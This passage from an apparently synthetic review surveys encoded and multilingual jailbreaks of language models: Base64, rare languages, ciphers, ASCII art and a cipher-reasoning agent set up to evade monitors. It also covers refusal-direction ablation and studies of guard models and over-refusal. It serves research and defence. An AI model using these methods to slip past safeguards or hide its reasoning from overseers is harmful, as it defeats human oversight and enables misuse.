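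Encoding the request alone did little, raising the number answered from one of 32 in plain English to three (9%). Claude answered only one of the requests sent in Base64 with nothing added, presumably the one about the stop sign. The attack worked much better when the model also had to reply in Base64. Wei and colleagues think this is because whether a model refuses depends partly on the words it has already written, which were now encoded too.

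The combined attacks added techniques that exploit competing objectives. On the 317 further requests, the two strongest combinations got harmful answers 86 to 93 percent of the time from GPT-4 and 87 to 89 percent from Claude. These figures show how weak the models' refusals were but do not measure the effect of encoding alone. A popular role-playing jailbreak with no encoding worked on GPT-4 for 75 percent of the 32 requests. It never worked on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play.

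When both request and reply were in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3 percent of the requests. But it refused only 6 percent, and the other 91 percent of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could answer a harmless question in Base64 about the name of the mythical horse with a horn, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. The weaker model was safe from this attack because it could not read the request. However, a single question is a rough test of reading, and Claude also got it wrong in Base64 although it answered 38 percent of the harmful requests.

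OpenAI seems to have fixed this weakness quickly. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried the Base64 attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got a harmful answer to one of 520 requests. They suggest that OpenAI had added protection against it. Numeric HTML codes had disappeared from Hotmail's spam almost as fast.

Not every later model had the same protection. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested two open Qwen2.5 models with 150 harmful requests encoded in Base64. The average harmfulness score was low, but about a fifth of the replies scored above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 8B because it could not decode Base64.

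### Does the checker have to be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse. A larger model can read more codes, and safety training then has to cover them all. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A safety mechanism that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request or answer written in it. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty.

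Guard models provide good evidence that refusals did not carry over to encoded requests. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports that two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, blocked at most 2% of harmful requests written in each of eight standard codes.

The history of spam suggests that a guard does not always need to read everything the model can. Hotmail's filters could treat numeric codes as a sign of spam without decoding them, and SpamAssassin caught most image spam by checking other parts of the message. A simple guard could likewise block everything it cannot read. But programmers have honest uses for Base64, and millions of people write in languages that a small guard handles poorly. The guard therefore needs to match the model's reading ability mainly so that it can stop encoded jailbreaks without turning these users away.

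### Translation into rarer languages

Yong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's refusals carried over to other human languages. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, four with little training data, four with a moderate amount and four with plenty. They then translated GPT-4's replies back into English and labelled them by hand, much as Wei and colleagues had done. The table shows the results for the four languages with little training data, with English as the control.

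| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages would have got at least one harmful answer to 79 percent of the requests, compared with 22 percent for the four languages with moderate data and 11 percent for the four with plentiful data. Each group allowed four tries, so the number of tries does not explain the difference. If success in one low-resource language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been 84 percent, so changing language was nearly as useful to an attacker as an independent try.

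GPT-4's unclear replies show that it did not always understand the requests. Sometimes it translated the request into English instead of answering it, repeated phrases, or mistook a computer "script" for the script of a play. Some of these mistakes may have come from Google Translate, but the study did not examine their causes.

Spam has no close equivalent to this attack. Graham's filter would have treated the words in a Zulu message as unseen and fairly innocent, but most of an American spammer's customers could not have read them. Someone attacking a chatbot can translate the answer back with almost no effort, so only the model needs to be able to read the translated request.

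### When a success is no use to the attacker

Yong and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it engaged with the harmful request. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they found GPT-4's replies mostly vacuous or incoherent. The original paper had printed part of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full replies that Souly, Lu and colleagues obtained contained nothing anyone could act on. The model had still failed to refuse, so their objection is about how much harm the failure could do.

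They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, to measure this. It contains 313 harmful requests whose answers a person can check, and a grader, usually another language model, that scores each reply as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates how specific and convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. A reply that does not refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.375. A program that only looks for refusal phrases would count the same reply as a complete success.

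To compare graders, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT's instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, are to choose the higher score when unsure.

Part of the difference came from jailbreaks making models less capable. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse, so any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. They also applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. This is the jailbreak tax described in the fourth prediction, at least for models of that period.

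An attacker who used the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three safety-trained models tested, so the benchmark did not show that the models were safe. But the most effective single methods used a second language model to revise the request repeatedly or to argue for it, and did not require encoding.

### Rarer languages in later models

Some later models still refuse less often in rarer languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English and 35 to 55 percent in four West African languages. The test used only 14 requests per language, so one reply changes the rate by 7 percentage points. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 46 points lower in Yoruba than in English.

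But Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well in the same study, and attacks on it seldom succeeded in any of them. A model can therefore learn to understand a language that has little training data and still handle harmful requests in it safely. The newer Gemini model refused only about 55 percent of requests in Yoruba in the other study, which is hard to reconcile with this result. But that study counted refusals rather than successful attacks, and a reply that does not refuse may still be harmless.

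Replies in these languages are often poor as well as unsafe. *AfriGuard* (2026) found many more replies with both faults in African languages than in English, and warned that a garbled reply can be mistaken for a refusal. *TukaBench* (2026) therefore recommends reporting harmful and off-target replies together. By that measure, models did worse in languages with less training data. They also refused many harmless requests, often nearly half, with no clear difference between English and the African languages.

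### Ciphers, and a cipher that was not there

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested models with a cipher method called CipherChat. The prompt gave the model the role of a cipher expert, explained the cipher, and showed three encoded examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. A new harmful request followed in the same cipher, and a program decoded the reply. The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 requests for each of 11 subjects, in English and Chinese. GPT-4 was also used to classify replies as safe or unsafe, and on requests about crime its labels matched those of human judges about 96 percent of the time.

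People first checked whether the replies made sense. With a letter-shift cipher, 94 percent of GPT-4's replies did, but none of the 50 checked from GPT-3.5 Turbo did. As with Base64, the weaker model could not read the encoded text well enough for the attack to work.

The most informative results come from changing the examples in the prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to English requests about crime when the examples were harmful and when they were harmless.

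| Form of the request | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-shift cipher | 73% | 26% |
| Morse code | 55% | 40% |
| Letters written as code numbers | 68% | 2% |
| Plain English, with talk of a cipher | 71% | 1% |

The prompt in the last row told GPT-4 that the conversation would be in "Cipher Code", but everything in it was ordinary English. It worked about as well as the real ciphers. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues suggest that language models have a secret cipher of their own, which the prompt brings out. Competing objectives are a simpler explanation, since GPT-4 was following a role and imitating examples. The rate fell from 71 to 1 percent when the researchers removed the role, and it was also only 1 percent with harmful examples and no mention of ciphers.

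The right-hand column is better evidence of mismatched generalization because it leaves out the harmful examples and its last row serves as a control, with the role and the harmless examples but no encoding. Unsafe replies rose from 1 percent in that control to 26 percent with the letter-shift cipher and 40 percent with Morse code. The encoding probably caused much of this increase, which is considerably smaller than the headline figures suggest.

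Writing letters as code numbers is almost the same trick as the numeric HTML codes that spammers used in 2003. It hardly worked on GPT-4 when the examples in the prompt were harmless. Even with harmful examples, Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96 percent of requests written this way, and none of those replies was unsafe. So at least one 2023 model could read a code and still refuse harmful requests written in it.

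CipherChat worked only with ciphers that the models had already learned. The models could not use a made-up random alphabet even when given more than ten examples. Some later open models fail on much simpler ciphers. No model in the 2026 tests that included Qwen2.5 could decode ROT13, which shifts each letter thirteen places, so the reported results omit that cipher.

### ASCII art that the models could hardly read

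*ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2024) replaced the words likely to cause a refusal with ASCII art, as spammers had done with "Xanax" in 2005, and left the rest of the request in plain English. It tested 50 harmful requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

On average, the attack succeeded 52 percent of the time when the attacker could use a range of fonts, compared with 1 percent for plain requests. Rates ranged from 20 percent for Llama 2 to 78 percent for GPT-3.5. Because 84 percent of replies contained no stock refusal phrase, counting all of those as successes would have made the attack look much stronger. Souly and colleagues found that this type of grader overstated harm by about 0.2 on their scale, but counting only the highest rating should reduce that problem.

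Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the models could read ASCII art. GPT-4 did best, but identified only 25 percent of single letters and digits. No model got more than about 3 percent of two- to four-character sequences completely right. The researchers believe the models often guessed the hidden word from the rest of the sentence.

This makes ArtPrompt a poor example of mismatched generalization, which requires the model to understand the disguised text. People could easily read the "Xanax" message, but the models were mostly guessing the missing word from context. The main comparison did not include the same request with a blank in place of the art, which would have been a useful control.

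If the problem is that models cannot read ASCII art, teaching them to read it might help. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on ASCII characters, and its accuracy at recognizing them rose from 10 to 72 percent. The share of replies with the highest harm rating fell from 72 to 64 percent, but that is a difference of only four replies out of 50 and could easily be chance.

They also tested three defences. Checking for improbable text barely reduced the attack's average success rate, from 52 to 50 percent. Lee and Ng had similarly found that strange-looking text was only weak evidence of a disguised word in spam. Splitting the text into different tokens left the average unchanged and raised the rate for GPT-4 from 32 to 56 percent. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model received it worked best, but the attack still succeeded 39 percent of the time.

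Less is known about how later models respond to ASCII art than about how they respond to Base64 or rarer languages. *ASCII Attack* (2026) criticises ArtPrompt's results for lacking a matched control, but its own attack does not require the model to read the art, so it does not show whether newer models still answer requests with words hidden in ASCII art.

### Refusing harmless requests too

Some later models refuse harmful requests about as often in a code they can read as in plain English. That counts against the first prediction, but it does not mean the models recognise harm in the code. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects. Each model received every request in plain text and in look-alike letters, which the models could decode at least 88 percent of the time.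 The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike | Harmless, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were written in look-alike letters, Llama refused harmless ones as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on what the request was for. A test that used only harmful requests would make all four models look safe under this encoding. Wei and colleagues included a harmless question as a control in 2023, but according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, later papers on encoded attacks did not.

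Some of the extra refusals came from the instructions sent with each encoded request, which announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it. With the same instructions around plain text, Llama refused 83 percent of harmless requests. Mentioning a cipher had made GPT-4 more willing to answer in 2023, but it made Llama less willing. The instructions made almost no difference to Qwen, whose extra refusals were caused by the altered letters.

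Zhang, Xu and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through three stages of training whose methods its developers had published. They measured the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. This gap grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 in look-alike letters. The improvement carried over almost completely, but the model remained about 35 points worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in disguised text. Most of the gain in both cases came from refusing fewer harmless requests.

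The first prediction therefore holds in a weaker form. Safety training carried over to disguised text unreliably. The strongest evidence of failure comes from GPT-4 in 2023, with low-resource languages, Morse code and the letter-shift cipher, but safety training did not always fail, as Claude 2's results with code numbers show. The two open guards missed nearly everything in standard codes, which fits the original prediction much better. This is expected, because guards are the part of a chatbot most like a spam filter.

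The cause is also less certain than the failures. Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called mismatched generalization and competing objectives a prominent hypothesis. Without the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that refuses Base64 requests has extended what it learned from plain text or was trained on Base64 examples.

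## 2024–2026: More capable models read more ciphers

The fourth prediction is that disguising an attacker's message makes it harder to read. Whether this holds depends on how well language models decode disguised text, and they have become much better at it since 2024.

### How well models decode

In spring 2025 leading models still did badly on ciphers that human codebreakers can solve. *CipherBank* (2025) tested general-purpose and reasoning models on classical ciphers, and the best score was 45.14 out of 100. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models could decrypt some easy ciphers but had great difficulty with medium and hard ones, perhaps because they had learned only the ciphers that were common in their training data.

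By October 2026, people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The work took six hours, and Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

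A model can read an encoded jailbreak without being able to break an unknown cipher, because the attacker can use a well-known code or explain the rule. *Rashid* (2026) gave a model text without telling it the language or the letter substitution. The model could not decode the text even when explicitly told to try, and it mistook Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English. Because attackers could supply the rule, they could use ciphers long before models could break them.

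### Harder ciphers for stronger models

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, attacked models from Anthropic and OpenAI with invented ciphers of varying difficulty. The attacks usually succeeded most often at intermediate difficulty. Models noticed the harmful request and refused when the cipher was too easy, and wrote nonsense when it was too hard. Stronger models could follow harder ciphers, so the most effective ciphers against them were harder. Within a model family, the stronger models also tended to give harmful answers more often when each was attacked with the cipher that worked best against it.

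Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 86.3 percent of 320 requests when the attacker could try up to 20 ciphers on each. Eleven older encodings, tried once each, together succeeded on 20.9 percent. The extra tries explain part of the difference, since repeated attempts more than doubled the success rate on every model. Vague or impractical answers probably explain little of it, because people checked the replies that an automated grader had flagged and rejected any of that kind.

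The models' scores on a general knowledge exam still fell steadily as the ciphers got harder, so an attacker needed a cipher hard enough to prevent a refusal but easy enough for the model to give a useful answer.

Huang and colleagues think that translation overloads the model, leaving less capacity for everything else, including detecting harm. This differs from mismatched generalization, in which the model reads the request well but has never learned to refuse in that code. If overload is the main cause, a model should start refusing requests in a cipher once it can read that cipher easily, and attackers will need a harder one. If mismatched generalization is the main cause, the old cipher could keep working until safety training covers it.

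*Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 50 harmless and 50 harmful encoded requests. Asked for the capital of France, the smallest model repeated "World!" over and over, while the two larger ones answered correctly. The larger models followed encoded conversations better and were less safe in them. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) found a related effect in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning mode seemed to help it resist simple ciphers but made it more vulnerable to complex ones.

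*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models as attackers in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable and less often when the target was. A person whose skill stays the same should therefore find it harder to talk each new model into misbehaving. Cipher attacks differ because they work only if the target is capable enough to follow the cipher.

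### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the jailbreak tax its name and defined it as a relative loss of accuracy:

relative loss = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy.

A model's baseline accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly without a jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, has a baseline of 64.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy averaged 39.1 percent under 28 jailbreaks. That is an absolute loss of 25.5 percentage points and a relative loss of 39.5 percent (25.5 ÷ 64.6).

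It is hard to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken to answer harmful requests, because judging a bomb design takes an expert and the model will not normally produce a design without a jailbreak for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about maths or biology. They also rewrote school maths problems to involve topics such as bombs and drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to solve them. Versions about unicorns and magic potions checked that an odd subject alone did not confuse the model. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers, leaving out refusals so that failed jailbreaks would not count as lost accuracy.

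The eight types of jailbreak differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Having a second language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy on maths by as much as 92 percent, while showing the target model many examples of forbidden questions being answered barely reduced it. On the reworded problems, Claude's accuracy fell by up to 26 percent. Souly and colleagues had found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to damage answers most, but Nikolić and colleagues saw no clear link between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

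They also found that the tax from most attacks was about as high for Llama models with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as for those with 8 billion or 70 billion. However, none of the eight types of attack used a cipher. The most similar was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest competition maths by more than 40 percent.

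### Anthropic's test of 28 jailbreaks

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models and far more ciphers. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role play and fake instructions. Most came from experienced testers trying to get past Anthropic's safeguards. They applied each jailbreak to five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology, and tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the question first. They kept the best result for each jailbreak and test, as a determined attacker would, and did the same for the baseline.

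The table gives averages over the five tests, calculated from the accuracies they published. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Jailbroken accuracy | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
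| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, most thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

The relative loss of accuracy fell more than fourfold, and the absolute loss almost threefold. The relative loss fell faster because stronger models also start from a higher baseline. For an attacker, the jailbroken model's accuracy matters more than either loss. With the most thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, and on average almost as well as Opus 4.5. The jailbreak still reduces accuracy, but it sets the attacker back by only about one model.

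Most of the remaining loss comes from CloningScenarios, a test about long laboratory procedures for copying DNA. Opus 4.6 with the most thinking fell from 97.0 to 73.2 percent on it. This was a larger absolute loss than Haiku's, though Opus's jailbroken score was still much higher than Haiku's normal one. Without this test, Opus's average relative loss would be about 3.5 percent. The published scores are consistent with a test of only 33 questions, so one answer would change the score by about 3 percentage points.

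The averages also mix ciphers with other methods. From Sonnet 4 onwards, jailbreaks without ciphers generally reduced performance by less than 10 percent, while the performance loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually. The average loss for ciphers alone is therefore probably higher than the averages in the table.

### Why ciphers cost accuracy

Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.793 between success at decoding the questions and accuracy in answering them. If the relationship is linear, differences in decoding account for about 63 percent of the variation in accuracy (0.793²). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' performance, but a few elaborate ciphers still reduced every model's performance considerably.

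The model also lost more accuracy when a jailbreak added more tokens to the question, and this also held when only ciphers were compared. After controlling for length, the researchers found no measurable effect from how unusual the text looked. Length may explain why accuracy fell so much on CloningScenarios, where the questions were already long and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests.

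Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need only memory. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a test needs by comparing models' best scores when they could reason first with their scores when they had to answer at once. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on a test of biological knowledge and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0 percent on the biology test and 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond.

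A possible reason is that small errors add up over several steps. Suppose a cipher lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 97 percent. Accuracy on a one-step question then falls by 2 percent. On a ten-step question, it falls from 90 percent (0.99¹⁰) to 74 percent (0.97¹⁰), a relative loss of 18 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding competes with reasoning for the model's capacity and that the resulting errors compound, but they did not test this. The link with reasoning is tentative because it rests on only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

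Haiku was an exception. It lost about as much on simple recall as on most of the harder tests, presumably because it often failed to decode the question at all.

Reading errors may also explain why Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less performance, while Nikolić and colleagues did not. A more capable model can learn to read a cipher that an earlier one could not. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from prompts that surrounded the question with a lot of new and misleading context, and better decoding would not help with those. The newer models may also be better at ignoring distractions.

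### What multiple-choice tests miss

Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions in place of harmful ones and assumed the losses would be similar. They tested only Anthropic's models, though they expect the trend to hold for others. Most of their jailbreaks do not get past the company's current classifiers, so a low tax does not mean an attack works.

Multiple-choice tests also make weak models look better at reading ciphers than they are. When the researchers had the model reason first and answer in a second step, they sent the answer options in plain text, so a model that could not read the question could still guess. An attacker's request for instructions gives the model no such options. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, scores 25 percent. Haiku scored 39.6 points above that level without the cipher and 14.1 points above it with the cipher, a loss of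 64 percent. Opus 4.6 with the most thinking lost about 8 percent.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance much more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, acting as an agent that could search the web and delegate work to other agents. At first it decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain English, which a monitor could easily have read, so the researchers told it to keep its thinking and messages in cipher. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, the average relative loss in performance was 40 percent. The loss was only 1.7 percent with a letter-shift cipher but 60.7 percent with Morse code.

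These figures are rough, because the agent kept to its cipher in only 27.5 to 76.5 percent of turns, depending on the cipher, and an attacker who worked on the method for longer might lose less. Still, the figures suggest that an attacker loses more by hiding a whole project than by hiding one question.

### Reasoning in ciphered text

A 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that models could translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they had to write their reasoning in it. This agrees with the agent test, but it also means that a model can decode a question correctly and still answer it badly. A model that decodes the question and then reasons in English avoids most of this problem.

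Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, could not get any of the open-weight models they tried to reason legibly in a letter-shift cipher, even about the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku could. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter open model on about 85,500 replies whose reasoning they had converted into the cipher, and tested it on 50 questions that required identifying a person and then a US state. Its ciphered reasoning named the right person 73.5 percent of the time and the right state 83.7 percent. Training can teach a model to reason in a simple cipher, but someone using a company's chatbot usually cannot retrain it and has to rely on what it can already do.

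### What a refusing model can do with a request it can read

The fourth prediction holds for weaker models, complex ciphers and long tasks. But when the strongest models answer single questions, disguising the question now makes the answer only slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to rely on this loss of quality, the jailbreak tax, for protection. Unlike spammers, attackers benefit whenever the model reading their messages improves.

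Attackers may not need a cipher. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, searches for a prefix that gets a question past a classifier and leaves the question in plain English. It reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only about 2 percent.

A model that decodes ciphers better also has more information for deciding whether to refuse. Fang and Marks found that while their model wrote in cipher, the activity in its later layers often matched the English words. They could reconstruct much of its reasoning from this activity without knowing the cipher. However, they had trained the model on English text converted into the cipher, so a cipher that a model developed by itself might be harder to recover.

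A model that can't read a request can only refuse everything in that format or risk answering a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues, who had tested small open models with look-alike letters, also tried a bold mathematical alphabet. Mistral 7B could not read it and refused every request, harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5 7B read it perfectly and refused 86 percent of the harmful requests and 9 percent of the harmless ones, separating them nearly as well as in plain text. Llama 3.1 8B read it just as well but refused 59 percent of the harmful requests and 41 percent of the harmless ones.

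## 2024–2026: Whether a disguised request goes unread or is read and answered

Llama 3.1 8B's results with the mathematical alphabet show that a model can read a disguised request and still not refuse it. *Unread or Unenforced?*, a September 2026 study of guards, separates two failures that an attack success rate counts as one. A guard may never represent the harmful content of a disguised request, or it may represent it and still return "safe".

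The two failures need different remedies. If a guard cannot read a code, training it on more verdicts will not help, because nothing inside it distinguishes harmful messages in that code from harmless ones. Its developers have to train it to read the code, decode the text first, or block whatever it cannot read. If the guard has read the text, that distinction is already present inside it, and more safety training can teach the guard to act on it.

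A word-based spam filter could miss a disguised word only by failing to recognise it. Graham's filter, for example, counted "Viagra" against a message whenever it recognised the word, though enough innocent words could outweigh it. A chatbot can also fail after decoding a request. It may not identify the request as harmful, or it may identify it as harmful and answer anyway. The term "mismatched generalization" covers both cases.

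### A direction for refusal

A model's replies do not show whether it missed the meaning of a disguised request or understood it and answered anyway, so researchers look at its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They often use a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, although the model may not use it.

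Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used an even simpler method on 13 open chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations *x* in each group, at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

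*r* = (mean of *x* for harmful instructions) − (mean of *x* for harmless instructions).

They computed a candidate for every layer and token position, then chose the one that best controlled refusal in a small trial. Removing the direction from an activation means subtracting the part that lies along it,

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*,

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then *r* is (4, 0) and *r̂* is (1, 0). Removing the direction turns an activation of (4, 3) into (0, 3), and adding *r* to (1, 3) gives (5, 3).

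Removing the direction throughout the models largely stopped them from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, then refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The experiment shows that one direction can turn refusal on and off in these models, but not that the direction represents harm. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

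### Recognising harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting markers that cue the model's reply.

The activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, so a harmful instruction that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful ones. By the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, and the same instruction resembled harmless ones.

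Zhao and colleagues considered another explanation, that the later position also represents harm and the model has misjudged it. To test this, they added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they shifted the activations for harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same shift made the model refuse without the added question.

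Jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong under some of them. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to detect harmful prompts. On jailbreaks that try to persuade the model, this method classified 75 percent of prompts correctly for one Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. The other jailbreaks they tested were role-play templates and strings of odd characters added to the prompt, so the results do not cover encodings.

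An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that successful jailbreaks did weaken the harmfulness signal in most of the models it tested. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most were not the ones that succeeded most often. The study checked its harmfulness direction by showing that it could cause refusals. Both of Zhao and colleagues' directions would pass that test, so the study may have measured a mix of the two.

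The closest evidence on encodings in chat models is *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three successful jailbreaks, one of which hid the request in computer code. The table summarises the pattern for Llama, and Qwen's was similar.

| Request | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
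|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | strong | strong | strong |
| Harmful, with role play | strong | weak | strong |
| Harmful, reworded by another model | weak | strong | strong |
| Harmful, hidden in code | weak | weak | moderate |
| Harmless | weak | weak | weak |

Before replying, the model registered the request hidden in code much as it would a harmless one. It had still read the request, since it understood it well enough to give a harmful answer. While writing that answer, it showed some recognition of the harm, but less than with the other two jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues argue that by then the model was already committed to answering.

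The reworded requests are harder to explain. The model answered them despite a strong refusal signal, so the two signals do not fully determine what a model does.

### Refusal in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that different languages share one refusal mechanism in the models they studied. They translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. When they removed the refusal direction computed from English, the models answered far more of the requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. If each language had its own refusal mechanism, developers would have to train each one separately.

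The models still refused much less in some languages. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9 percent of the harmful requests in English, 29.2 percent in Korean and 82.9 percent in Yoruba. Some of the Yoruba answers may have been useless, because the test measured compliance, not quality. The languages share a refusal mechanism, so harmful requests in the weaker languages probably do not activate it strongly enough. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba.

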